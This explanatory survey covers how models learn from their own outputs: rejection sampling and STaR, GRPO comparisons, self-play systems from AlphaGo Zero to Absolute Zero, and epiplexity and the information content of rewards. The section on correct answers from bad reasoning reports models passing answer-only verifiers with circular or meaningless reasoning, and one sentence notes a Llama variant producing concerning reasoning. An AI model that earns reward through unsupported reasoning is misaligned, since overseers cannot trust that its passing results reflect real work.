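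Training is more stable without the push away from wrong answers. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that the objective then has an upper limit, because a correct answer's probability cannot rise above 1. With the push, an algorithm can keep raising the objective forever by lowering the logarithm of a wrong answer's probability.

Researchers disagree about how much worse a model performs when it learns only from its correct answers. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model this way and raised its average score on three benchmarks from 23.6% to 56.1%, compared with 56.3% using GRPO. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) found that GRPO scored 8 to 11 percentage points higher on number puzzles, even after trying nine configurations of the filtering method on each set of problems and only one of GRPO.

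Xiong and colleagues had about 860,000 problems and drew new answers at every iteration, while Chaudhry had at most 100 problems and drew all the answers once, from the base model. Three rounds of sampling recovered 3.2 points of a 10.9-point gap, although rerunning an evaluation on a different machine could shift a score by up to 2.3 points. Chaudhry did not test new answers at every step, so the two results don't contradict each other. They suggest that filtering works much better when the model keeps generating new answers. *WHALE* (2026) does this by updating the model after each batch of accepted rollouts and using the new weights to generate the next batch.

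### Problems the model never solves

Even with hints, STaR trained on only 28.7% of the GSM8K training questions. Singh and colleagues obtained at least one correct solution for about 5,000 of the 7,500 MATH problems. The base model failed all 192 attempts at each of five problems in Chaudhry's mixed set of 100. The 34 hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers.

This imbalance probably affected the results. On hard test problems, Chaudhry's base model scored 29.0%. The models trained on filtered answers scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, while GRPO on the mixed set reached 58.0%. Chaudhry did not cap the number of answers per problem, so a more careful filter might have done better.

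Developers can help a model learn more from problems it hasn't solved by adding information from outside the loop. STaR does this by giving the model the correct answer as a hint. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put solved examples into some of the prompts during GRPO training and gradually withdrew them. On Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code, the success rate was 26.3%, compared with 5.0% for GRPO alone. The test prompts did not include the examples, so the model had retained something from them. The examples are source documents that an inventory could list.

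Failed attempts can also contain useful work. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) trained agents to fix software bugs and used a second language model to mark the faulty steps in failed runs. Training on the successful runs and the other steps from the failed runs raised the share of bugs fixed by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 when they discarded the failed runs.

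### Correct answers from bad reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer will also accept reasoning that does not support that answer. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a blind guess is right 20% of the time. With four blind guesses per question, 59% of the questions would produce at least one correct answer, and the verifier would accept it along with its worthless reasoning.

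Zelikman and colleagues found circular arguments among their model's correct answers. The model would write that the answer must have some property mentioned in the question, then that its chosen option had this property and was therefore correct. Sampling more randomly produced more correct answers with bad reasoning, and on addition problems the written working eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Singh and colleagues left out STaR's hint because, in early experiments, it substantially increased the number of correct answers with incorrect reasoning.

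The filter can still improve the average quality of reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR. They were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher. Checks on the intermediate steps, such as Yuan and colleagues' arithmetic check, remove some of the bad reasoning that remains.

### Loss of variety

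A model can produce many correct answers without improving when it is trained on them. Yuan and colleagues' 33-billion-weight model got an average of 88.7 out of 100 attempts right on each training question, but these contained only 2.78 distinct lists of equations. The 7-billion-weight model got 53.3 right, with 5.25 distinct lists. Training on its own answers left the 33-billion-weight model's accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.5% compared with 54.6%. Pooling answers from several models helped the 7-billion-weight model much more than its own answers had, raising its accuracy to 49.3%.

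Training on correct answers can further reduce the variety of a model's answers. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a mathematics model only on its correct answers and another only on its wrong ones. They measured the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. Reinforcing correct answers improved pass@1, but for *k* above 8 the model did worse than the base model. It had become more reliable on its usual approach and less likely to try another. Penalising wrong answers preserved variety and improved results across the range of *k*.

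Xiong and colleagues found that training on correct answers alone improved the model faster than GRPO at first, but the variety of its outputs fell quickly. Progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO overtook this method. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) confirms the rapid loss of variety but finds that the benefits of training only on wrong answers depend on the model.

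This loss does not always occur. After ReST-EM, PaLM 2-L did better than its base model at every value of *k* that Singh and colleagues tested. They restarted training from the base model each round and capped the number of solutions per problem, which may have kept the model's answers varied.

### What an inventory can list

A file of kept answers shows which methods the model was trained to imitate, which a set of prompts and a verifier would not show. An auditor could read the saved solutions to *x*² + *x* − 12 and count how many use the quadratic formula. The file is training data in the ordinary sense, and a developer can list it, count its tokens and search it.

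An earlier model wrote the file, however. To find out where a method in it came from, the auditor would have to examine that model, the problems it attempted and the filter that selected its answers. For DeepSeek-R1, the auditor would also have to examine the models before that one. The model that wrote the 600,000 reasoning examples had trained on filtered output from R1-Zero, which was made by training DeepSeek-V3-Base with reinforcement learning.

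The fresh model in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* did not inherit the weights of the model that wrote its examples, so any habit the earlier model had learned from rewards could reach it only through the text of those examples. An inventory listing only the million examples would include that text but omit the reward training that shaped it.

A larger model may also write the solutions. Singh and colleagues' smaller model, PaLM 2-S, learned more from solutions by the larger PaLM 2-L than from its own. A dataset described only as "model-generated solutions" could therefore contain either the trained model's own successes or methods it could not yet use reliably.

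The filter also affects what the file contains. *Zephyrus-R1*'s preference for shorter responses would favour short answers whichever model wrote them. The file also does not record what the filter removed. In the example with 1,000 problems, it would omit 2,800 wrong answers and all 497 unsolved problems, so a reader could not tell whether the model had failed at those problems or never attempted them.

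## How self-play produces skill without human examples

Rejection sampling gives a model new solutions to learn from, but people still have to supply the problems. In self-play, copies of a model, or one model in different roles, compete or set each other tasks, so the training generates problems as well as solutions. The best-known results come from board games, where the rules alone determine who won.

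### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Early versions of AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned to predict the moves of human experts before improving through self-play. One of them beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and trained on no human games.

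AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and gives a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass), along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. In each simulation it repeatedly picks the move *a* in position *s* that maximises

$$Q(s,a)+k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

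until it reaches a position it has not examined before. *Q* is the average result that earlier simulations predicted for the move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *k* is a constant. The second term is large for moves that the network favours but the search has seldom tried. The search therefore starts with the network's suggestions and gradually concentrates on the moves that turn out well. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the winner, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there.

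The search usually finds stronger moves than the network would choose by itself, so it can act as the network's teacher. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but looking ahead shows that the move captures a large group of stones, and 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations end up trying it. The training target for that move is then 75%. At the end of the game, the program records the result *z* as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss and adjusts the weights to reduce

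$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term brings the predicted result *v* closer to the actual one. The second brings the network's move probabilities *p* closer to the search's probabilities π, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

This is a form of expert iteration that searches much more thoroughly than the sampling and filtering in ReST-EM. The search also gives more detailed feedback than a verifier that returns 1 or 0 for a whole rollout, because it provides a target for every move in every position. At the start of training, the only reliable signal is the score of a finished game. Once the network can evaluate positions near the end of a game, the search can use those evaluations to assess earlier positions.

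In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play and beat AlphaGo Master 89 to 11. Master used the same algorithm but started by training on human games. The match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also used handcrafted features of the board.

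For a closer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network predicted human moves better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero also found several corner sequences that professionals play, and later preferred variants new to human players. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early.

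Much of the program's strength depends on searching during play. The 40-day version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone, playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055. A 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning, so testing only the network would have badly underestimated the whole program.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and called the result AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero had relied on the fact that a Go position plays the same way when rotated or reflected. AlphaZero dropped this shortcut, which does not work in chess. Its remaining built-in knowledge was the rules, the grid layout of the board, the typical number of legal moves (used to set how much random exploration to add), and a cap on the length of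 a game.

AlphaZero trained a separate network for each game, on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go. The chess run took nine hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero lost none to the champion chess program Stockfish and eight to the champion shogi program Elmo. In a longer match against Stockfish under slower time controls, it won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018). During training, it also found and played the 12 most common human chess openings.

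Self-play is a general method, but each network it trains has only a narrow skill. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### AlphaProof

A game of Go always starts from an empty board, and in self-play the opponent is about as strong as the player. Mathematics has no single starting position from which every other problem follows, so Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) gave AlphaProof, their adaptation of AlphaZero, a very large set of problems in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

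AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The equivalent of a game position is the list of statements still to prove, and the equivalent of a move is a tactic, a short command that changes this list. One tactic in the paper defines *p* as the smallest prime factor of *n*! + 1, the first step in a standard proof that there is no largest prime. A network with 3 billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof will need. A tree search explores the suggestions, and each tactic lowers the score by one point, so shorter proofs score higher.

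Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Lean's main library. For the reinforcement learning stage, a version of Google's language model Gemini translated about 1 million human-written problems into about 80 million Lean statements, so most problems had many different translations.

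Many of these translations may have been wrong, but they were still useful because AlphaProof tries either to prove or to disprove each statement, and Lean checks the result. If a translation leaves out the condition that *n* is positive and the statement becomes false, AlphaProof can learn from finding a counterexample. So neither people nor the translator had to supply a proof or know whether a statement was true, though people did roughly determine which topics AlphaProof practised.

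This stage took about 80,000 processor-days. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of a set of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search, so the network had become much better at guiding the search. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it earned a score equivalent to a silver medal, though AlphaProof needed days of computation.

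For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also trains while it is being used. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them before returning to the original. This raised the share of problems solved on two test sets by about 15 percentage points over a 12-hour search. This training changes the network after the main run, so a list of sources compiled at release could not include the variants.

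### Absolute Zero

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes its own problems and solves them, and Python checks its work.

Each task is built around a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the model proposes a program that returns the second-smallest number in a list, with the input [5, 2, 9]. Python runs the program and gets 5. The three kinds of task each hide a different part:

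- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 5.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input. Python accepts any list that makes the program return 5, such as [1, 5].
- In induction, it sees several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, and has to write the program. Python tests this program on pairs that the solver has not seen.

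Before accepting a proposal, Python checks that the program runs without an error, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same result twice. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average score, *r̄*, over several attempts:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

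The proposer earns nothing for tasks that the solver always or never gets right because, as with GRPO, they would give the solver nothing to learn from. It gets 0.125 if the solver succeeds in seven of eight attempts and 0.875 if the solver succeeds in one. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for the hardest task that the solver manages at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. Badly formatted responses receive a penalty. The training algorithm keeps a separate baseline for each combination of role and task type, so it does not compare a proposal with a solution.

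The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it. After that, the proposer received a few of its earlier tasks and a request to write something different.

The main experiments started from two 7-billion-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, one specialised in code. The table shows average scores on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. Open-Reasoner-Zero was also trained by reinforcement learning, but on 57,000 curated mathematics problems.

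| Starting model | Further training | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The large gains in mathematics are surprising because all the training tasks were about code. In the same comparison, models trained on human-written coding problems improved in mathematics by only 0.65 points on average.

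Training on self-written tasks came impressively close to training on curated ones in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but the results don't show that it is better. The researchers emphasise that their best model beats the previous best, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 1.8 points overall. However, their model started from the coding version of Qwen2.5, while Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary version. When both start from the ordinary version, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on human problems, is ahead by the same 1.8 points.

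The gain also depends on the starting model. Absolute Zero added 5.7 points to a coding model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 to the one with 7 billion and 13.2 to one with 14 billion. Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, gained 3.2 points from Absolute Zero and 4.5 from a method that used human problems. The Llama version also occasionally produced reasoning that the researchers found concerning, although nothing in the setup was designed to produce it.

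R-Zero is a variant that has no program to check the answers. The solver answers each question several times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. The proposer gets more reward for questions at the edge of the solver's ability. This allows training on questions that Python could not check, but if the solver usually makes the same mistake, the vote will reward that mistake.

### Why self-play stalls

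AlphaGo Zero improved smoothly throughout training, but self-play with language models often stops working after a few rounds. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples. R-Zero's performance peaked early and then declined. Absolute Zero's proposer tended to drift towards trivial programs that return their input, much like the example it had started from. Other systems needed carefully tuned prompts or occasional correct answers from outside to keep working.

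Liu and colleagues argue that the loop can keep producing data without producing anything more for the model to learn. A program that returns its input is too easy to teach the solver anything. At the other extreme, a solver asked to recover the input of a good encryption function gets data it cannot distinguish from noise. Useful tasks lie between these extremes, and how difficult they should be depends on the solver's size and how much computation it can use. Liu and colleagues call what a solver with those limits can extract from the data "learnable information" and estimate it with a measure called epiplexity.

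Rewarding difficulty does not guarantee that this information will increase. A proposer could generate tasks that multiply two 5-digit numbers, then two 10-digit numbers, then two 20-digit numbers. Each task is harder than the last, but the solver needs no new method. A pass-rate reward like Absolute Zero's does not distinguish this sequence from one that introduces a new idea each time.

Liu and colleagues tested their explanation on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information, and induction tasks contained considerably more than the other two kinds. As the solver grew larger, the amount it could extract rose and then fell, which they attribute to larger models memorising the data instead of finding patterns in it. Over repeated rounds of self-play, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply and did not steadily increase.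 Meanwhile, the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive.

They suggest three changes. Improvements in the solver should feed back into the proposer and the verifier, so that the tasks keep pace with the solver. The model should get more weights or more time to reason as the tasks become richer. The proposer should also seek outside material, such as documents, because a closed loop can only rework what is already in the model's weights. The experiments are small and diagnose the problem without testing these changes. Researchers have also not yet widely validated epiplexity as a measure.

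This account also suggests why self-play is easier in board games. In Go, the opponent improves along with the player, and neither side can make the game trivial because people fixed the rules in advance. A model that proposes coding tasks has no fixed rules to stop it from making them trivial. AlphaProof avoids this problem by drawing on 80 million statements that it did not choose.

### Self-play from random weights

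A language model that practises on its own tasks may be drawing on anything it read in pretraining. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed that possibility by starting from two networks with random weights. The generator writes short programs. The learner receives only the programs' output and learns to predict it one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

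The programs run on a simple universal machine, which could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. It has a row of cells, each holding a byte, and eight basic instructions. The program `+[.++]`, for example, adds 1 to an empty cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2 to it, giving 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. Every string of instructions runs without an error, so even a generator with random weights produces usable programs. One instruction reads a random byte, so the same program can print different sequences.

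In each round, the generator writes new programs, and the procedure adds some earlier programs and slightly altered versions of successful ones. The machine runs them all. The learner takes one training step on the output, and a policy gradient similar to GRPO's updates the generator.

Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can be as unpredictable as it likes just by printing random bytes. They instead reward output that continues what the learner has recently been learning. In round *e*, program *i* with output *yᵢ* earns

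$$r_i=\Big|\big\langle\nabla_\theta L(y_i;\theta_e),\;P_e\odot(\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\big\rangle\Big|$$

The first part is the gradient, which shows how training on this output would change the learner's weights. The second part is how the weights have changed since the halfway point of the run so far, with *P* adjusting the scale for each weight. The reward is large when the two point in similar directions. It is small for output the learner has mastered, which produces almost no gradient, and for random output, whose gradient has little to do with the learner's past progress.

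The learner then had to predict data that neither network had trained on, including web text, photographs, speech, melodies, DNA and computer code. Its error is measured in bits per byte, where guessing uniformly among all 256 values costs 8 bits. On each kind of data, the best error *L* for a given amount of computing *C* fell along a curve of the form

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

For text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removed about a quarter of the error above the floor *E*. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099, or reductions of 10% to 20%. However, these values compare only how fast the error falls. The floor is higher for a learner that has never seen text, and a model with 1 million weights still needed 5.34 bits per byte on web text. It had learned some of the regularities of text but was far from able to write it.

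The DNA results look even better, with an α of 0.435, but part of that improvement is easy to achieve. The file uses only eight different byte values, so a model can get from 8 bits to 3 by learning which values occur, without learning anything about the order of the bases. The 1-million-weight model reached 2.29 bits.

Random programs for the same machine were much less useful. A learner of that size trained on them needed 7.75 bits per byte on text. Training on random grammars, which produce nested patterns like those in language, worked better than self-play for text and code but worse for images, music and speech.

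The reward explains only part of the advantage over random programs. In one test, Cowsik and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round, so that a program's reward no longer depended on its own output. The error on text rose from 5.34 to 5.96 bits, still far below the 7.75 bits for random programs. Most of the benefit on text therefore came from something else in the procedure, perhaps reusing and altering earlier programs.

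The learner could also pick up a rule from examples in its input without changing its weights, which is called in-context learning. Given enough examples, it was almost always right when reversing a string, looking up the value paired with a key, or tracking a stack (a list in which the last item added is the first removed). It also improved at finding the largest or smallest of several numbers and at adding two numbers. When adding, it first predicted the most common bytes, then switched to copying earlier ones. After about four examples it got the lower half of the sum's binary digits right, and after about eight it got the upper half right too. Learners trained on random programs showed little of this ability, and those trained on grammars did well only at looking up values.

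Some of the generator's programs printed recognisable mathematical sequences, with each number reduced to fit in a byte. The researchers looked for five kinds and estimated how many rounds random sampling would need, on average, to find each one:

| Sequence | Example | First found in self-play | Expected with random programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Round 0 | About round 105 |
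| Geometric | 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 | Round 256 | After round 53,000 |
| Fibonacci-type | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 | Round 512 | After round 53,000 |
| Quadratic | 9, 25, 59, 111 | Round 512 | After round 53,000 |
| Cubic | 0, 254, 236, 74 | Round 512 | After round 53,000 |

The figure of 53,000 is a lower bound, because none of the 164 million random programs the researchers drew printed any of the last four kinds. With no successes in *n* attempts, the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or 1.8 in 100 million here. At 1,024 new programs per round, the first success would then take more than 53,000 rounds on average. Self-play may have found the sequences earlier than the table shows, because the researchers saved its programs only every 256 rounds.

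Cowsik and colleagues gave the generator some human help by adding ten shortcut instructions to the original eight, for operations that programmers often need. One of them triples a number and moves it to the next cell, which is most of what a program must do to produce the geometric sequence in the table. The shortcuts don't explain the difference between the two columns, because the random programs used them too, but they did make such sequences easier to find.

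Natural data was never used to train the networks' weights, but it influenced the results indirectly because the researchers used the error on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate for each model size. They also chose the reward after trying several at small scale. This indirect influence affects the results on images and audio less than those on text and DNA. All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, so it is unclear whether the trend continues at the size of current language models.

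Self-play might be more useful as preparation for ordinary training than as a replacement for it. After self-play, a network with 24.4 million weights needed 320 million tokens of audio data to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that started with random weights. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. These figures exclude the self-play, and the difference in error between the two networks had narrowed considerably by the end of training.

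### What people supplied

Several of these systems have "zero" in their names, but they did without different things.

| System | Starting point | Source of tasks | Source of feedback | Training documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | Random weights | Games against itself | Rules of the game | None |
| AlphaProof | Network trained on code, mathematics and proofs | About 1 million human problems, translated by a model | Lean | 300 billion tokens and 300,000 proof steps, plus the problems |
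| Absolute Zero | Pretrained language model | Its own programs, after one example | Python | Those behind the starting model |
| R-Zero | Pretrained language model | Its own questions | Majority vote | Those behind the starting model |
| Self-Play Pretraining | Random weights | Programs from the generator | The learner's progress | None, but text and DNA guided the settings |

Absolute Zero used self-play to train a coding model. The only source material it added was a program that returns its input, yet the model's average score in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1.

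## Where the information in a self-taught model comes from

A pretrained model that improves through self-play may be drawing on anything in its pretraining documents, but AlphaZero had no documents to draw on. Its training code and the rules of chess are short, yet its trained network holds megabytes of weights that encode openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces. Two standard results in information theory seem to rule out getting that much information from such a short program.

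### The AlphaZero puzzle

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, set out the puzzle. Suppose *W* is some fact about the world, *X* is data about it, and *Y* is anything a program computes from *X*. The data processing inequality is

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W)$$

where *I* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but the sharpened picture can't reveal more about the plate than the blurred one did.

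The other result concerns Kolmogorov complexity. *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, so a million digits of π have low complexity because a short program prints them. If a program *f* turns *x* into *f*(*x*), then for some fixed constant *c*

$$K(f(x))\le K(x)+K(f)+c$$

AlphaZero's training is a program of this kind. It makes random choices, but computers usually generate random numbers deterministically from a short number called a seed. Suppose the rules, the training code and the seed fit in 100 kilobytes. By Kolmogorov's measure, the final weights then contain little more than 100 kilobytes of information, however large the file is, because anyone with those 100 kilobytes could rerun the training and get the same weights.

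Both results are correct, but they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out the best move in any chess position from the rules alone and would gain nothing from AlphaZero's weights. Everyone else lacks the thousands of hours of processor time that went into training them. Finzi and colleagues therefore measure information relative to how much computing an observer can do, and by that measure computation can create information for a limited observer.

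They prove this for a simple case, the random number generator. A secure generator can stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. By Shannon's measure of uncertainty, the output contains at most 256 bits of information. But no practical program can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance, so to any such program the output looks like a million bits of noise. Noise contains nothing to learn, so explaining AlphaZero requires a measure that separates learnable structure from noise.

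### Epiplexity

That measure is epiplexity, which Liu and colleagues used to diagnose stalled self-play. It starts from the task of describing data *X* in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts: a program *P* that assigns a probability to every possible version of the data, and the extra bits needed to pick out the actual version. The program must run within a time limit *T*:

$$P^*=\underset{P\in\mathcal P_T}{\arg\min}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\},\qquad S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\big]$$

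Here |*P*| is the program's length in bits. Epiplexity, *S*, is the length of the program that gives the shortest total description. The time-bounded entropy, *H*, is what that program still can't predict. Three invented datasets of a million bits each show the difference:

| Data | Best program | Epiplexity | Unpredictable remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 010101… | "Repeat 01" | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
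| Coin flips | "Each bit is equally likely" | Close to 0 | 1,000,000 bits |
| Text | A model of common words and phrases | 50,000 bits | 600,000 bits |

Suppose a more detailed model of the text would take 100,000 bits and cut the remainder to 580,000. It would be 50,000 bits longer than the simpler model but would shorten the remainder by only 20,000, so the best description leaves out the extra detail.

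Nobody can search through every program, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and watching its error fall:

$$|P|\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Big(\log_2\tfrac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\tfrac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big)$$

*Zᵢ* is a piece of training data, *Pᵢ* is the network just before it trains on that piece, and *P_M* is the finished network. The sum is the area between the error curve and its final level. If the error averages half a bit per token above that level over a billion tokens, the estimate is 500 million bits, or 62.5 megabytes. The error never falls on random data and falls almost at once on repetitive data, so both give small areas.

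This estimate involves a heuristic step. Finzi and colleagues also give a more rigorous estimate, which adds up the differences between a student network's predictions and its teacher's during training. It takes 2 to 10 times as long and usually gives values several times lower. The two methods mostly agree on which datasets have more epiplexity, so the figures are more useful for comparing datasets than as absolute amounts.

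Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1, to test whether computation creates structure. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify one. The researchers started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models soon predicted rule 15 as well as possible, but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, their error kept falling slowly, which means high epiplexity. The three programs are almost identical and used the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 gave the models much to learn.

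Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A model without enough computing power to simulate every step has to learn the patterns and what happens when they collide. Above a certain amount of computing power, a model that writes out the intermediate rows did better, probably because it could just apply the rule, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly. AlphaZero is like the weaker model in that it can't search a chess game to the end, so it needs strategy.

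The structure in high-epiplexity data is not necessarily useful for a particular task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves first and the other with the final position first. Putting the position first made the games harder to predict and raised their epiplexity. Models trained on that format were better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model on each of five text collections and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and the average score on seven other tasks. This result is encouraging, but the sample of collections is very small.

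Cowsik and colleagues used epiplexity, a measure of learnable structure, to check whether their program generator kept improving. They trained new learners on programs from longer and longer periods of self-play. Programs from longer periods had more epiplexity, and the learners trained on them predicted text, audio and images better. More computing kept adding learnable structure, unlike in the language-model self-play that Liu and colleagues examined.

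### How many bits a reward carries

A different calculation suggests that reward training adds very little to a language model. If a model passes a test with probability *p*, the result carries on average

$$h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. A result that everyone expected carries almost nothing, and the maximum of 1 bit requires a success rate of 50%. These are the most that 10 million rollouts could supply:

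| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Total for 10 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.25 megabytes |
| 10% | 0.47 | 586 kilobytes |
| 1% | 0.08 | 101 kilobytes |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 14 kilobytes |

Pretraining supplies far more information than reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the rate at about 3 bits per token for most of a pretraining run, compared with less than one bit per million tokens for reinforcement learning on very long tasks. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain DeepSeek-R1-Zero's base model supply about 5.5 terabytes. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supply at most 0.7 megabytes, or twice that if the format score is counted separately. Both totals are upper limits on what the model learns, which may be much less.

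The company Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives a proof of the limit for policy-gradient algorithms such as GRPO. The score affects each update *G* only through the advantage. If the response itself reveals nothing new about the reward function *R*, everything the update reveals about *R* must pass through the advantage:

$$I(G;R\mid\text{history})\le H(\text{Adv})$$

*H*(Adv) is the entropy of the advantage, which is about one bit for a pass/fail score.

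A developer who lost a trained model could reproduce its weights by rerunning the training with the same base model, questions, training code, random seed and file of pass/fail results. For 10 million rollouts, that file would need at most 1.25 megabytes, which limits how much information the results could have added to the model. Rejection sampling has the same limit. The kept answers may run to billions of tokens, but if the model wrote them itself, the filter contributed only a yes or no for each.

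If the developer also had the verifier and the answer keys, they would not need the results file, because the verifier could score every attempt again. By this accounting, the rewards would add no information beyond the verifier and the keys, just as AlphaZero's games added none beyond the rules. The bit count is a valid upper limit on the information training takes in from outside, but like the data processing inequality, it does not measure how much useful structure the computation produced.

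### What a few bits can change

A small number of bits can also have a large effect if they are well chosen. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, froze the 7 billion weights of a Qwen2.5 model and used GRPO to train just 13 numbers. Fixed random matrices spread these numbers, which take up 26 bytes, through the network. The model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when all the weights were trained.

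On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the model scored 91% when the same 13 numbers were trained with GRPO, but only 83% when they were trained on sample solutions. The size of the GRPO gain is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in its text and 88.2% in a table.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference between training on sample solutions and training on rewards to what the model has to store in each case. Nothing in a sample solution marks which tokens matter, so the model has to learn the author's wording along with the method. A reward contains far fewer bits, but all of them are about whether the attempt succeeded. Over many attempts, features that correlate with success build up in the weights and the others cancel out.

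Twenty-six bytes are too few to encode a method for solving word problems. Nearly everything the model needed must already have been in the frozen weights, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar examples. Their result covers one family of models and a fairly easy skill, so it does not settle whether reward training can add abilities in general.

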